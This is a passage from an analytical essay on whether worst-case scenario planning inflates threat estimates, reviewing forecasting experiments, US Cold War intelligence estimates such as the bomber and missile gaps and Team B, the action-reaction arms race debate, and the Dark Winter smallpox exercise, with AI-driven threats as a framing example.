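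Governments often consider such dangers one at a time, without adding up their probabilities. If Northland pays for a programme against any attacker with more than a 5 percent chance of striking, the workshop leads to two programmes, one of them aimed at Southland. If the officials had divided their original 10 percent among four attackers, at 3, 3, 2 and 2 percent, none would have exceeded the threshold. They might then have paid for better hospital software, which helps against all four.

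Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues showed in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Within each group, some students only read the description, while others also imagined catching the disease and living with it. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to fall ill. Students who tried to imagine the hard ones thought it less likely than those who had only read about them, apparently because they took their difficulty imagining the illness as evidence that they wouldn't catch it.

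Worst-case exercises therefore may not inflate every threat. If the result carries over to AI, a workshop should raise officials' fear of a drone attack on a stadium, which is easy to picture. It could lower their fear of someone slowly corrupting the data that a hospital's AI learns from, which is harder to picture. The students were judging an invented disease and their own health, so the experiment shows the likely direction of the effect on officials but not its size.

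### Does scenario training make forecasts worse?

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test, whose result appears to contradict his earlier one. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the team that included Tetlock. In the first year, the team randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or no training. The volunteers then gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

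The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

Volunteers with scenario training were modestly more accurate than those with none, and volunteers with probability training did slightly better still. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in a question's first week had average scores of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). In the last week of a question, however, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams. In the second year the researchers kept only the probability training.

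The two findings are compatible because the scenario training also warned against the mistakes Tetlock had found. It taught people to imagine more futures, but not to overpredict change or let their probabilities add up to more than 1. Later versions did the same. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes less than an hour of instruction a year, including the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. So the tournament shows that people can imagine many futures without losing accuracy if they are also taught to avoid these mistakes. It did not test the more common kind of workshop, where nobody mentions probability.

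The volunteers also got unusually good feedback. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and they could revise their answers until the question closed. A police chief who reads a scenario about AI crime set in 2035 will wait years to learn whether it was wrong.

A smaller study more closely resembles an ordinary workshop. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues taught 40 students in Turkey to brainstorm, a technique that intelligence analysts also learn. The students wrote scenarios of what might follow within six months if Turkey barred Syrian refugees. The researchers had not asked for predictions, but the first scenarios contained up to 17 each. Turkey did act a few weeks later, so the researchers could check them. On average, 45 percent of a student's predictions came true.

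That result is respectable for students with little training, especially as the researchers counted a prediction as wrong if they found no evidence for it. But over half the scenarios were rated "high" for quality, so a reader who treated a well-made scenario as a forecast would have been wrong more often than right. The students gave no probabilities, and the study had no comparison group without the training, so it cannot show whether writing the scenarios made the students overrate anything.

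### "Plausible" and "probable"

Foresight reports usually describe their scenarios as plausible, not probable. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people treat those words differently. The researchers recruited 264 people online, all of whom had degrees but were not experts. Each saw diagrams of the forces that might push Covid deaths in England or house prices in the United Kingdom up or down, and gave a high and a low value for a future month. The researchers asked some for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

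For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable", depending on how complicated the diagram was, £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible", and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising". The authors conclude that people understand "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. That is a little too strong for house prices, where "plausible" produced a somewhat wider gap, but for Covid deaths the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

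Derbyshire and colleagues measured how extreme a value people would name, not how likely they thought it was or whether it proved accurate. They worry about missed threats rather than inflated ones. If planners ask for plausible futures and get probable ones, they will miss the disasters that nobody expects. The researchers recommend asking for surprising outcomes instead, which supports using more imagination in worst-case planning. The result also gives some reason to doubt that calling a scenario "plausible" warns readers that it may be unlikely. A minister who reads that an AI attack on hospitals is plausible may think it is fairly likely, though the study did not test this because its participants were producing estimates, not reading reports.

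Officials often get no probability estimate that would correct an exaggerated sense of how likely a threat is. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described prediction in US national security as largely limited to scenario planning, without any assessment of likelihood. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic (2020) argues that governments should combine scenarios with probabilistic forecasts.

### What happens inside agencies

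Participants in these experiments faced few consequences for being wrong. Security officials work under other pressures. Those often cited are greater blame for missing a threat than for overstating one, budgets that depend on threats, caveats that get dropped, and secret evidence. All of these could produce threat inflation, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Uneven blame gives analysts a reason to warn early, and Tetlock's scoring of experts suggests that a false alarm may do little to make an expert more cautious about the next one. LeCompte reports that experts whose predictions had failed used a small set of excuses, one of which was that they had made the right mistake given the stakes. After a failed prediction, hedgehogs changed their views by 19 percent of the amount required by Bayes's theorem and foxes by 59 percent. When hedgehogs were right, they moved by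 80 percent. These experts did not all work for security agencies, so the finding is about professional pride as much as blame. It is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one, that uneven blame raises the probabilities an agency reports.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that people who try to imagine "black swans", or rare and drastic surprises, stop caring about their false positive rate. He was discussing a US National Intelligence Council report on the world in 2030, which listed such events. He also said that the precautionary principle leaves governments too vulnerable to "worst case scenario imaginings". He recalled that experts whom RAND brought together in the 1960s wrongly predicted an accidental nuclear war and a Maoist invasion of Southeast Asia, and missed the collapse of the Soviet Union and the internet. Still, the council's list included a pandemic, and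 one did occur in 2020.

The best evidence on working analysts suggests that they don't exaggerate threats. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were accurate, and they erred mostly by being less certain than they could have been. Most of the forecasts were routine judgements about foreign politics, which offers many past cases to learn from, unlike a first attack by AI. Still, anyone who claims that intelligence agencies habitually exaggerate has to explain this result.

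Agencies have an obvious financial motive to overrate threats. A unit that exists to fight AI-driven crime will find it easier to grow if ministers expect such crime. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than other agencies did. But these motives don't prove that budgets raise estimates. People who already think a threat is serious are more likely to join the unit that deals with it, so its estimates could be high even if nobody there considered the budget. A finance ministry has the opposite motive, since it gains when a threat looks small. A good test would compare the estimates of similar analysts when their own budget is at stake and when it isn't.

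There is better evidence that caveats get lost, although losing them does not always make the danger look greater. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent. According to Friedman's *The Value of Precision*, their report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's writer expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. In the Iraq dossier of 2002, the loss of caveats had the opposite effect and made the threat look greater.

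Foresight reports can also lose their caveats on the way to the public. Policy Horizons Canada, a Canadian government foresight body, published a list of 35 disruptions that might affect the country, including a civil war in the United States. *Significant Concerns*, an article by the security consultancy TAL Global, presents the civil war as part of "Canada's Strategic Preparedness Plan" and calls a future in which AI "runs wild" a "plausible reality", though it later says that the events are not guaranteed. The firm sells security advice, so it has its own reasons to sound alarmed, and nothing suggests that a minister was misled. The example only illustrates how a scenario's status can change in a headline.

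Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct because outsiders cannot check a classified assessment. In the case of Iraq, the public learned how thin the evidence was only after the war had begun. It is hard to tell whether secret assessments are more inflated than open ones, since the evidence would itself be secret. An agency can still check its own judgments, however. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes an internal British government site where civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff make anonymous forecasts and find out how accurate they were.

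### Evidence from serving officials

None of the experiments described here tested serving security officials on AI scenarios. Their participants were political experts, students, online volunteers and forecasting tournament entrants. The evidence from officials is mostly testimony. Members of the US Coast Guard who took part in scenario exercises told the researcher Peter Scoblic that the work had changed how they thought about their mission and about time (interview in Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move*, 2020). Their accounts support the idea that scenarios affect how officials think, but don't show that officials came to see any threat as more likely.

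Fiction may also occasionally influence how leaders judge a threat. In 1998 President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials how realistic it was. His administration sought more money for defence against biological weapons that year. But American officials had been worrying about such attacks since a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway three years earlier, so nobody can say how much, if at all, the novel affected the request.

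A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give half of a group of police chiefs a report with four detailed scenarios of AI-driven attacks, give the other half the same facts without the scenarios, and ask everyone for the probability of an attack within five years. They could ask again six months later, since an effect that fades before the next budget would matter little. Tetlock's results suggest that the chiefs who read the scenarios would give higher probabilities, and that warning them to make their probabilities add up would narrow the gap.

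## What did worst-case estimates do in the Cold War?

Historians can now compare many of the secret American estimates from the Cold War with the forces the Soviet Union went on to build. The officials who wrote them, working under pressure, made some very large mistakes, more often overstating the danger than understating it. The evidence that those mistakes determined what the United States built is weaker, and the evidence that Moscow armed in response is weaker still.

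Before the Cold War, scientists including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The article warns against mistaken "sprints" for new technology, but it defends the scientists' decision, given how little they knew in 1942. It adds that without the American project, the Soviet Union could not have stolen the secrets that let it build its own bomb so quickly.

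### The bomber gap and the missile gap

US intelligence analysts hedged towards the most plausible worst case in their Soviet estimates, Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. He says they believed that an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Garthoff worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s and later helped negotiate arms control with Moscow. His history draws on declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal judgements agreed among the US intelligence agencies, with any dissents recorded.

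Policymakers could also use the alarming part of an estimate and disregard the rest. In April 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but judged that even this many would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. NSC 68, the main statement of American Cold War strategy, used the number and ignored the judgement. The State Department's analysts and all the military intelligence offices had dissented from that judgement, and within two months the CIA gave way and dropped it.

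The bomber gap scare began in 1955. Over the next two years, the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never fielded more than about 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. Analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft factories, so they relied on assumptions about what Soviet planners must want. In 1954 they had predicted 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, because American planners would have wanted tankers if their bombers lacked range. The Soviet Air Force had never refuelled a plane in the air, and the Soviet Union acquired only about 70 tankers. The CIA at first accepted the US Air Force's bomber projections, but its own study of the aircraft plants, helped by U-2 spy plane photographs, had ended the scare by 1958.

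By then the missile gap had replaced it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies had previously expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December 1957 they estimated that 100 would be in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the true number in 1961 was four.

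The agencies disagreed widely. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower figures than the CIA, while in June 1961 the Air Force still expected as many as 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. They disagreed partly about why Soviet missile tests had paused for a long time in 1958 and 1959. Air Force analysts thought the missile worked and was already going into service. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the engineers had run into trouble. Satellite photographs settled the matter during 1961. Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first missile while they waited for a better one.

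Greg Thielmann gives a simpler cause in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. For the first two years, analysts mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build, and politicians compared that with how many the United States *planned* to build. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that it was now getting an estimate of what the Soviet Union probably would do. Thielmann's organisation campaigns for arms control, but this point does not depend on its politics.

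High estimates helped the Air Force and Senator John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Thielmann does not claim to know whether the Air Force exaggerated on purpose. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, soon found that the gap was in America's favour, but he insisted in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. The Army and Navy also had a motive, since spending on Air Force missiles left less money for them, so their better record does not prove that they were more honest.

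Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He boasted that his factories "were turning out missiles like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The five steps don't account for a rival who wants others to overestimate its strength.

### What the United States built

Fear of a bomber gap helps to explain how many B-52s the United States bought, but not why it developed the bomber, which first flew in 1952, before the fear arose. In 1956, after hearings full of alarm about Soviet air power, Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, mainly for B-52s.

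Work on Atlas, the first American ICBM, began years before Sputnik, and the missile became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty. The Navy had also started on Polaris, its submarine-launched missile, before the missile-gap scare. Minuteman, a smaller ICBM that could wait ready in an underground silo, won approval in early 1958, when the alarm was at its height. The scare probably sped up all three programmes, but Minuteman is the only one it might have created.

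It is harder to say whether the worst-case estimate explains the size of the American force. McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) lists 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Garthoff calculates that the United States added 1,060 missile launchers and bombers between 1963 and 1967. The agencies had already cut their estimates drastically in September 1961, so the estimate they withdrew cannot explain that increase by itself.

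McNamara's explanation was worst-case planning. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case", he said in the speech. In 1961, he recalled, the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs and he had no evidence that it planned to build a large force, but it had the factories to do so. He conceded that the United States had therefore built against what the Soviet Union might do, and ended up with a larger arsenal than it would have needed had it known Soviet plans. McNamara was resisting pressure for a large missile defence system in 1967, so it suited him to say that the country had overbuilt. Still, he had made the decisions, and his account is the best evidence that worst-case planning enlarged an American programme. It also shows the limits of better intelligence, because satellites had corrected the count of existing Soviet missiles but could not rule out the future ones McNamara was planning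 against.

Garthoff is cautious about the influence of the estimates. He says that officials took them very seriously, but that American forces were generally not designed to match or counter Soviet ones. Douglas MacEachin, who once ran the CIA's analysis, doubted that its military intelligence had much effect on policy. Most likely, the two gaps helped the armed services get more of what they already wanted, and get it sooner.

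### Team B and the second missile gap

In the mid-1970s, several hard-line members of the president's intelligence advisory board complained that the estimates had become complacent. They wanted a panel of outsiders to review the same secret intelligence and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, which became known as Team B.

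Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also considerably overestimated the plane's range, overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them. Team B treated the lack of evidence as a warning, a standard under which analysts could never report good news. It also denied that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces, although Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending.

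Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. He is not a neutral judge, because he had worked on the arms talks that some of the panel's backers wanted to end, but the figures on weapons support his conclusion. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, accepted that some projections were wrong but thought the exercise was useful. He believed it forced analysts to see that Soviet leaders considered nuclear superiority worth a great deal of money.

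The panel's conclusions soon leaked to the press, though Garthoff thinks they had little effect on the official estimates. The agencies made a similar mistake on their own. Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, and analysts overestimated the missiles' accuracy as a result. By 1978 they estimated that a Soviet first strike could threaten the Minuteman force by 1980 or 1981. Politicians called this the "window of vulnerability". A few years later the agencies lowered their accuracy estimates and moved the projected date of the threat to the early 1990s.

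The programmes outlived the estimates that officials had used to defend them. Supporters of the MX missile had argued that the country needed it because Minuteman silos were becoming vulnerable. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft recommended putting MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, and the Air Force did so. By then the programme was continuing for some reason other than escaping the vulnerable silos.

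Officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan cited estimates that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts concluded that it had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown at all. When this became public in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his colleagues stopped mentioning the "spending gap", but the American build-up continued. If the estimate had been the main reason for the build-up, the revision should at least have prompted a review.

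### When the estimates were too low

The same agencies sometimes erred badly in the other direction. The table uses Garthoff's figures.

| Soviet forces | What the agencies estimated | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800, projected in 1955–57 | never more than about 150 |
| Medium bombers | about 700 by 1958 | more than twice as many by 1960 |
| ICBMs in mid-1961 | up to 500, estimated in December 1957 | 4 |
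| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961, estimated in 1960 | 709 when the force peaked in 1964 |
| ICBMs in mid-1970 | 400–700, estimated in 1964 | 1,371 |

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American analysts overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those that could reach only Europe and Asia. Both errors came from the mistaken assumption that Soviet planners shared American priorities. American analysts thought of Europe as "peripheral", but Soviet planners faced NATO nuclear forces nearby and built their own forces accordingly. In October 1963 the agencies still admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale".

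U.S. intelligence analysts also underestimated the Soviet ICBM force from 1963 to 1968. Even the Air Force's dissenting 1964 estimate of 600 to 900 missiles by 1970 was far too low. The analysts assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also said that it wanted only deterrence and had decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs.

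A constant worst-case bias cannot explain these errors. For Soviet ICBMs, the misjudgement factor in the Richardson equations, which is 1 when an estimate is accurate, would have been as high as 125 in the forecast for 1961 and about 0.4 in the forecast for 1970 (using the middle of the range). Analysts were blamed more for missing threats than for overstating them, but this cannot be the whole explanation either, because it was about as true in 1964 as in 1957. Their assumptions about Soviet aims mattered at least as much. Garthoff still judges that the agencies overstated the Soviet threat for most of the Cold War, though he says that after the early 1960s they usually counted existing forces correctly and were wrong about future ones.

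The low estimates also did harm. Garthoff traces the alarm of the 1970s partly to them, because Soviet forces had grown well past what the agencies had predicted and critics could say that the CIA had been naive. Underestimating a threat can therefore lead to exaggeration ten years later, which is a reason to aim for accuracy rather than for low estimates.

### How analysts left out American influence

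Analysts almost never considered that American policy, including the response to their own estimates, might affect what Moscow built. Garthoff says that, with rare exceptions, they treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed facts that good intelligence would uncover. One reason was that they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive, and a country bent on conquest would arm whether or not it felt threatened.

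Bureaucratic rules made this worse. From the late 1940s the armed services insisted that only the Pentagon should judge how American and Soviet forces would perform against each other. Intelligence analysts who were not allowed to assess American forces could hardly judge how threatening those forces looked from Moscow. When Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence under Carter, included such comparisons in the estimates, the military intelligence chiefs objected so strongly that the 1980 estimate contained two complete sets of key judgements.

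Some estimates did not assume the worst, and their record was mixed. In 1966 analysts reasoned that Soviet leaders would keep their build-up modest to avoid provoking a larger American one, and predicted 800 to 1,100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1971. The Soviet Union passed that total in 1970. The State Department did better ten years later, when it dissented from the military services' talk of Soviet world domination and argued that Moscow was working hard to avoid falling behind American technology.

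### Did Moscow react?

In the late 1960s, McNamara popularized the action-reaction claim that one side's build-up causes the other's. The evidence for it begins with Cuba. In December 1960, Air Force intelligence warned that within two years the Soviet Union might sense an advantage and force the United States to fight or back down. A crisis did come in October 1962, but the Soviet Union backed down, and Garthoff says the crisis arose from Soviet weakness in strategic weapons. Medium-range missiles in Cuba could hit American cities at a time when Moscow had few ICBMs able to reach them.

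The number of Soviet ICBMs then levelled off at 209 until 1965, before climbing to 1,371 in 1970 and about 1,600 by 1975. Between 1968 and 1972 the Soviet Union added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers, almost exactly the 1,060 that the United States had added in the previous five years. On an action-reaction view of the arms race, the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States after a humiliation.

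The match is less close for ICBMs alone. The Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 in 1969 and kept building. But about 310 of its missiles with intercontinental range had targets in Europe and Asia, and relations with China were bad enough that the Soviet army on that border grew from 15 divisions to more than 50. Without those 310, the Soviet total in 1975 would have been about 1,290. The totals alone cannot show whether the remaining excess was meant to offset America's lead in bombers and warheads, was a bid for superiority, or was built because nobody wanted to close the factories.

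Interviews with former senior Soviet defence officials give some evidence about Soviet motives. In 1995 a Pentagon contractor, BDM, completed a study based on these interviews, and the National Security Archive made the study public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). One general remembered a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when asked to press a button and wanted to know whether it was really only an exercise. According to a summary on History News Network, the study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Moscow's fear of a first strike.

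The study also contains evidence for the other side. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes the study's conclusion that the number of Soviet weapons depended mainly on a defence industry that needed steady production. Soviet officials did respond to American advances in weapon quality. If that is right, a larger American force would not have made Moscow build many more missiles, but a new kind of American weapon might well have led it to develop one too.

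The adoption of multiple warheads fits this account. In 1970 the United States began to put several warheads on each missile, each with its own target, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975. American officials defended the new warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and intelligence estimates of those defences were again too pessimistic. In the late 1960s the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could deploy up to 7,000 launchers for interceptor missiles. Some analysts in the Air Force and the Pentagon argued that the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, must secretly be able to shoot down missiles, because they thought it made no sense as a defence against American bombers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and a protocol of 1974 then limited each country to one site with 100 launchers.

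All five steps are at least visible in this case, but two of the links between them are weak. The United States kept adding warheads after the treaty had removed the supposed reason for them, and Garthoff describes them as simply a better way to extend its lead. By 1980 it had 9,200 warheads on its long-range forces and the Soviet Union had 6,000. The Soviet Union may have copied the idea because it was cheap and effective, much as DeepSeek learned from o1, rather than out of fear.

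### The case against action-reaction

In 1979 Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, gave critics of the action-reaction theory their favourite line. Testifying to a congressional budget committee about his department's funding, he said that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." He was relying on estimates of Soviet spending that the CIA would soon cut by half. Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing about three years before he spoke, but they had levelled off at a high level, so he was right that the Soviet Union was still building. Only the second half of his remark contradicts the action-reaction theory, which predicts that the Soviet Union would build when America built.

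The political scientist Matthew Kroenig quotes Brown in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), where he gives four reasons why the races that the spiral model predicts often fail to start:

- A state may not want to match its rival. For decades China was content with a small nuclear force while the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads.
- It may not be able to afford to. France in the Cold War aimed for enough weapons to deter a Soviet attack, and North Korea cannot hope to match the United States today.
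- Its own institutions may get in the way. The Chinese Communist Party has been reluctant to let submarine crews go to sea with nuclear weapons.
- It may be building for reasons of its own, such as bureaucratic pressure or political ambition, and would do so whatever its rival did.

Kroenig's first three reasons explain why a country might not respond, but they apply poorly to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, which wanted parity and found the money for it. He also sets a high bar by looking for rivals that match each other warhead for warhead. France built its arsenal largely in reaction to the Soviet threat, though it did not try to match the Soviet arsenal. His fourth reason is stronger because it offers another explanation for the Soviet build-up. Kroenig thinks the United States will probably need a larger nuclear force, and that even an arms race would be better than a failure of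 deterrence. His policy would be harder to defend if countries commonly responded to each other's build-ups.

Dodge (2026) makes a stronger attack in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington-area research group that argues against American nuclear restraint. She calls action-reaction a "pathology" and says that hostile states arm to advance their political aims. Her main Cold War example is the 1972 ABM Treaty, whose supporters expected that if neither side could shoot down missiles, neither would need many more of them. Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the same institute and a former Pentagon official, reports in *The Missile Defense "Arms Race" Myth* (2021) that between 1972 and 1982 the warheads on Soviet ICBMs rose from about 1,500 to almost 6,000, and those on submarine missiles from about 500 to 1,500.

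Costlow took these figures from *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon publication that Garthoff accuses of selecting and embellishing its data to magnify the threat, but they are consistent with Garthoff's own total for 1980. Dodge also cites General Nikolai Detinov, who worked on Soviet arms control policy and called the American push for the treaty a "pleasant surprise" because it left Moscow free to spend more on ICBMs. The figures and Detinov's testimony are good evidence against the specific prediction that limits on missile defence would bring limits on missiles.

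It is much weaker evidence that Moscow ignored American restraint in general, because the United States showed little restraint in warheads. Dodge writes that Soviet forces grew "even as the United States stopped its nuclear buildup". The United States did stop adding launchers in 1967, but it then multiplied the warheads on them. Its lead in warheads was growing when the treaty came into force, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads in 1972 would have seen an American build-up.

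Dodge's contrast between political aims and reactions is also too sharp. She describes how Admiral Tirpitz wanted a German fleet strong enough that Britain, even after defeating it, would have too weak a navy to hold its place in the world. That was a political aim, but it also meant that Germany had to decide how many ships it needed by counting British ones.

The institute's 2021 study was more careful. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the superpowers influenced each other and object mainly to the idea of a race that the United States led. They interviewed former officials, but several of these had managed American nuclear policy and were unlikely to say that it had provoked the Soviet Union. Their most useful source is a history that Ernest May and three other scholars wrote for the Pentagon in 1981, with access to secret records. May and his colleagues rejected the claim that each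 side built "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, and found "complex patterns of mutual influence". Costlow quotes the rejection but leaves out the mutual influence. The historians also warned against sweeping generalisations about "inexorable Soviet designs", which counts against explaining the competition by Soviet ambition alone.

In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack but did not race to match the American build-up, which fits neither Brown's remark nor a simple spiral. In 1981 they ordered an intelligence alert for signs of an attack, which produced the VRYAN system, and their alarm peaked in late 1983. Yet Soviet military spending kept growing at about 2 percent a year until 1985, then grew at about 3 percent a year before falling by 15 percent in 1989. Supporters of the American build-up credit it with wearing the Soviet Union down, while Garthoff gives more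 weight to Mikhail Gorbachev's new view of security and the strain on the Soviet economy. Soviet fear was still dangerous, because a government that expects a surprise attack may misread an exercise or a false alarm.

### Which of the five steps are on record?

| Case | Threat described | Officials overrated it | United States built because of it | A rival felt threatened | The rival built in turn |
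|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Yes, mainly by scientists | Yes, though with good reason in 1942 | Yes | Not Germany | The Soviet Union did, with stolen secrets |
| Bomber gap | Yes | Yes | In part: extra B-52s | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Missile gap | Yes | Yes | In part: the speed and perhaps the size of programmes | Probably, by 1962 | Plausible, but industry and China offer other reasons |
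| Soviet missile defences | Yes | Yes | In part: multiple warheads | Probably | Yes in timing; the motive is uncertain |
| Team B and the "window of vulnerability" | Yes | Yes | Mostly a justification | Yes, by 1981 | Hardly at all |

The first two columns are well supported because the United States has declassified so many of its estimates. The third depends on testimony such as McNamara's and on what happened to a programme after its justification had gone. The last two require the Soviet equivalents of these estimates, and Garthoff wrote that adequate information on them was still lacking. The available evidence suggested that Soviet analysts considerably exaggerated the West's hostility and strength and, like the Americans, always assumed the other side would start the war.

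## When does studying a threat mean building the capability?

In the Cold War cases, a president or Congress had to accept an estimate of the threat before anyone built a weapon in response. But an agency may create a version of a threat to find out how bad it is, which requires neither that acceptance nor any exaggeration of the threat. Outsiders who hear of the work can't easily tell it from a weapons programme.

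Suppose Northland's health ministry wants to know whether its vaccine would stop a germ that Southland might one day make. It could consult experts, hold a war game, or make the germ and test the vaccine against it. Making the germ gives the firmest answer but leaves Northland with the germ. So a rough way to judge whether a study has become a capability is to ask whether anyone could do harm with what remains when the study ends.

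### The Dark Winter exercise and the money that followed

By that standard, Dark Winter, the best-known American exercise on germ attacks, built no capability. It was a war game about smallpox, held on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists four hosts: its own predecessor at Johns Hopkins University, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security, and a terrorism-prevention institute in Oklahoma City. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, so most younger Americans had no protection.

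The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) describes how players in the Dark Winter exercise faced a smallpox attack in three states while tension rose in East Asia and Southwest Asia. After thirteen days of game time, 16,000 people in 25 states had caught the disease, and it had spread to 15 other countries. The organisers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. Epidemiologists who studied past outbreaks have mostly put the figure at about half that, so the game was close to a worst case. The final script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), shows that the players learned of events through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Such vivid detail led Tetlock's experts to overestimate how likely their scenarios were, and it may have made a smallpox attack seem likelier to the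 players too.

Few people noticed the game at first. Most who heard about it were not very alarmed, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh medical school's magazine. Nunn told a House hearing in July that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency", but no large new programme followed that summer. After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people.

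Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year by 2003. In November 2001 the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $428 million, to have enough for every American. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines against germ attacks and similar threats.

The attacks explain most of the size and timing of this spending. Congress had the same warning from Dark Winter in July and did little. The exercise probably had more influence on what the money bought. The letters contained anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, so they alone cannot explain a smallpox vaccine for the whole population. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, nine months before the exercise, and officials also feared that Iraq or another state had obtained the virus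 from old Soviet stocks. *Chapter 26* of The Rumsfeld Papers shows in an endnote that Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary at the time, cites the exercise in his memoir. This suggests that senior officials knew of the exercise, but it is not evidence that the exercise changed a budget.

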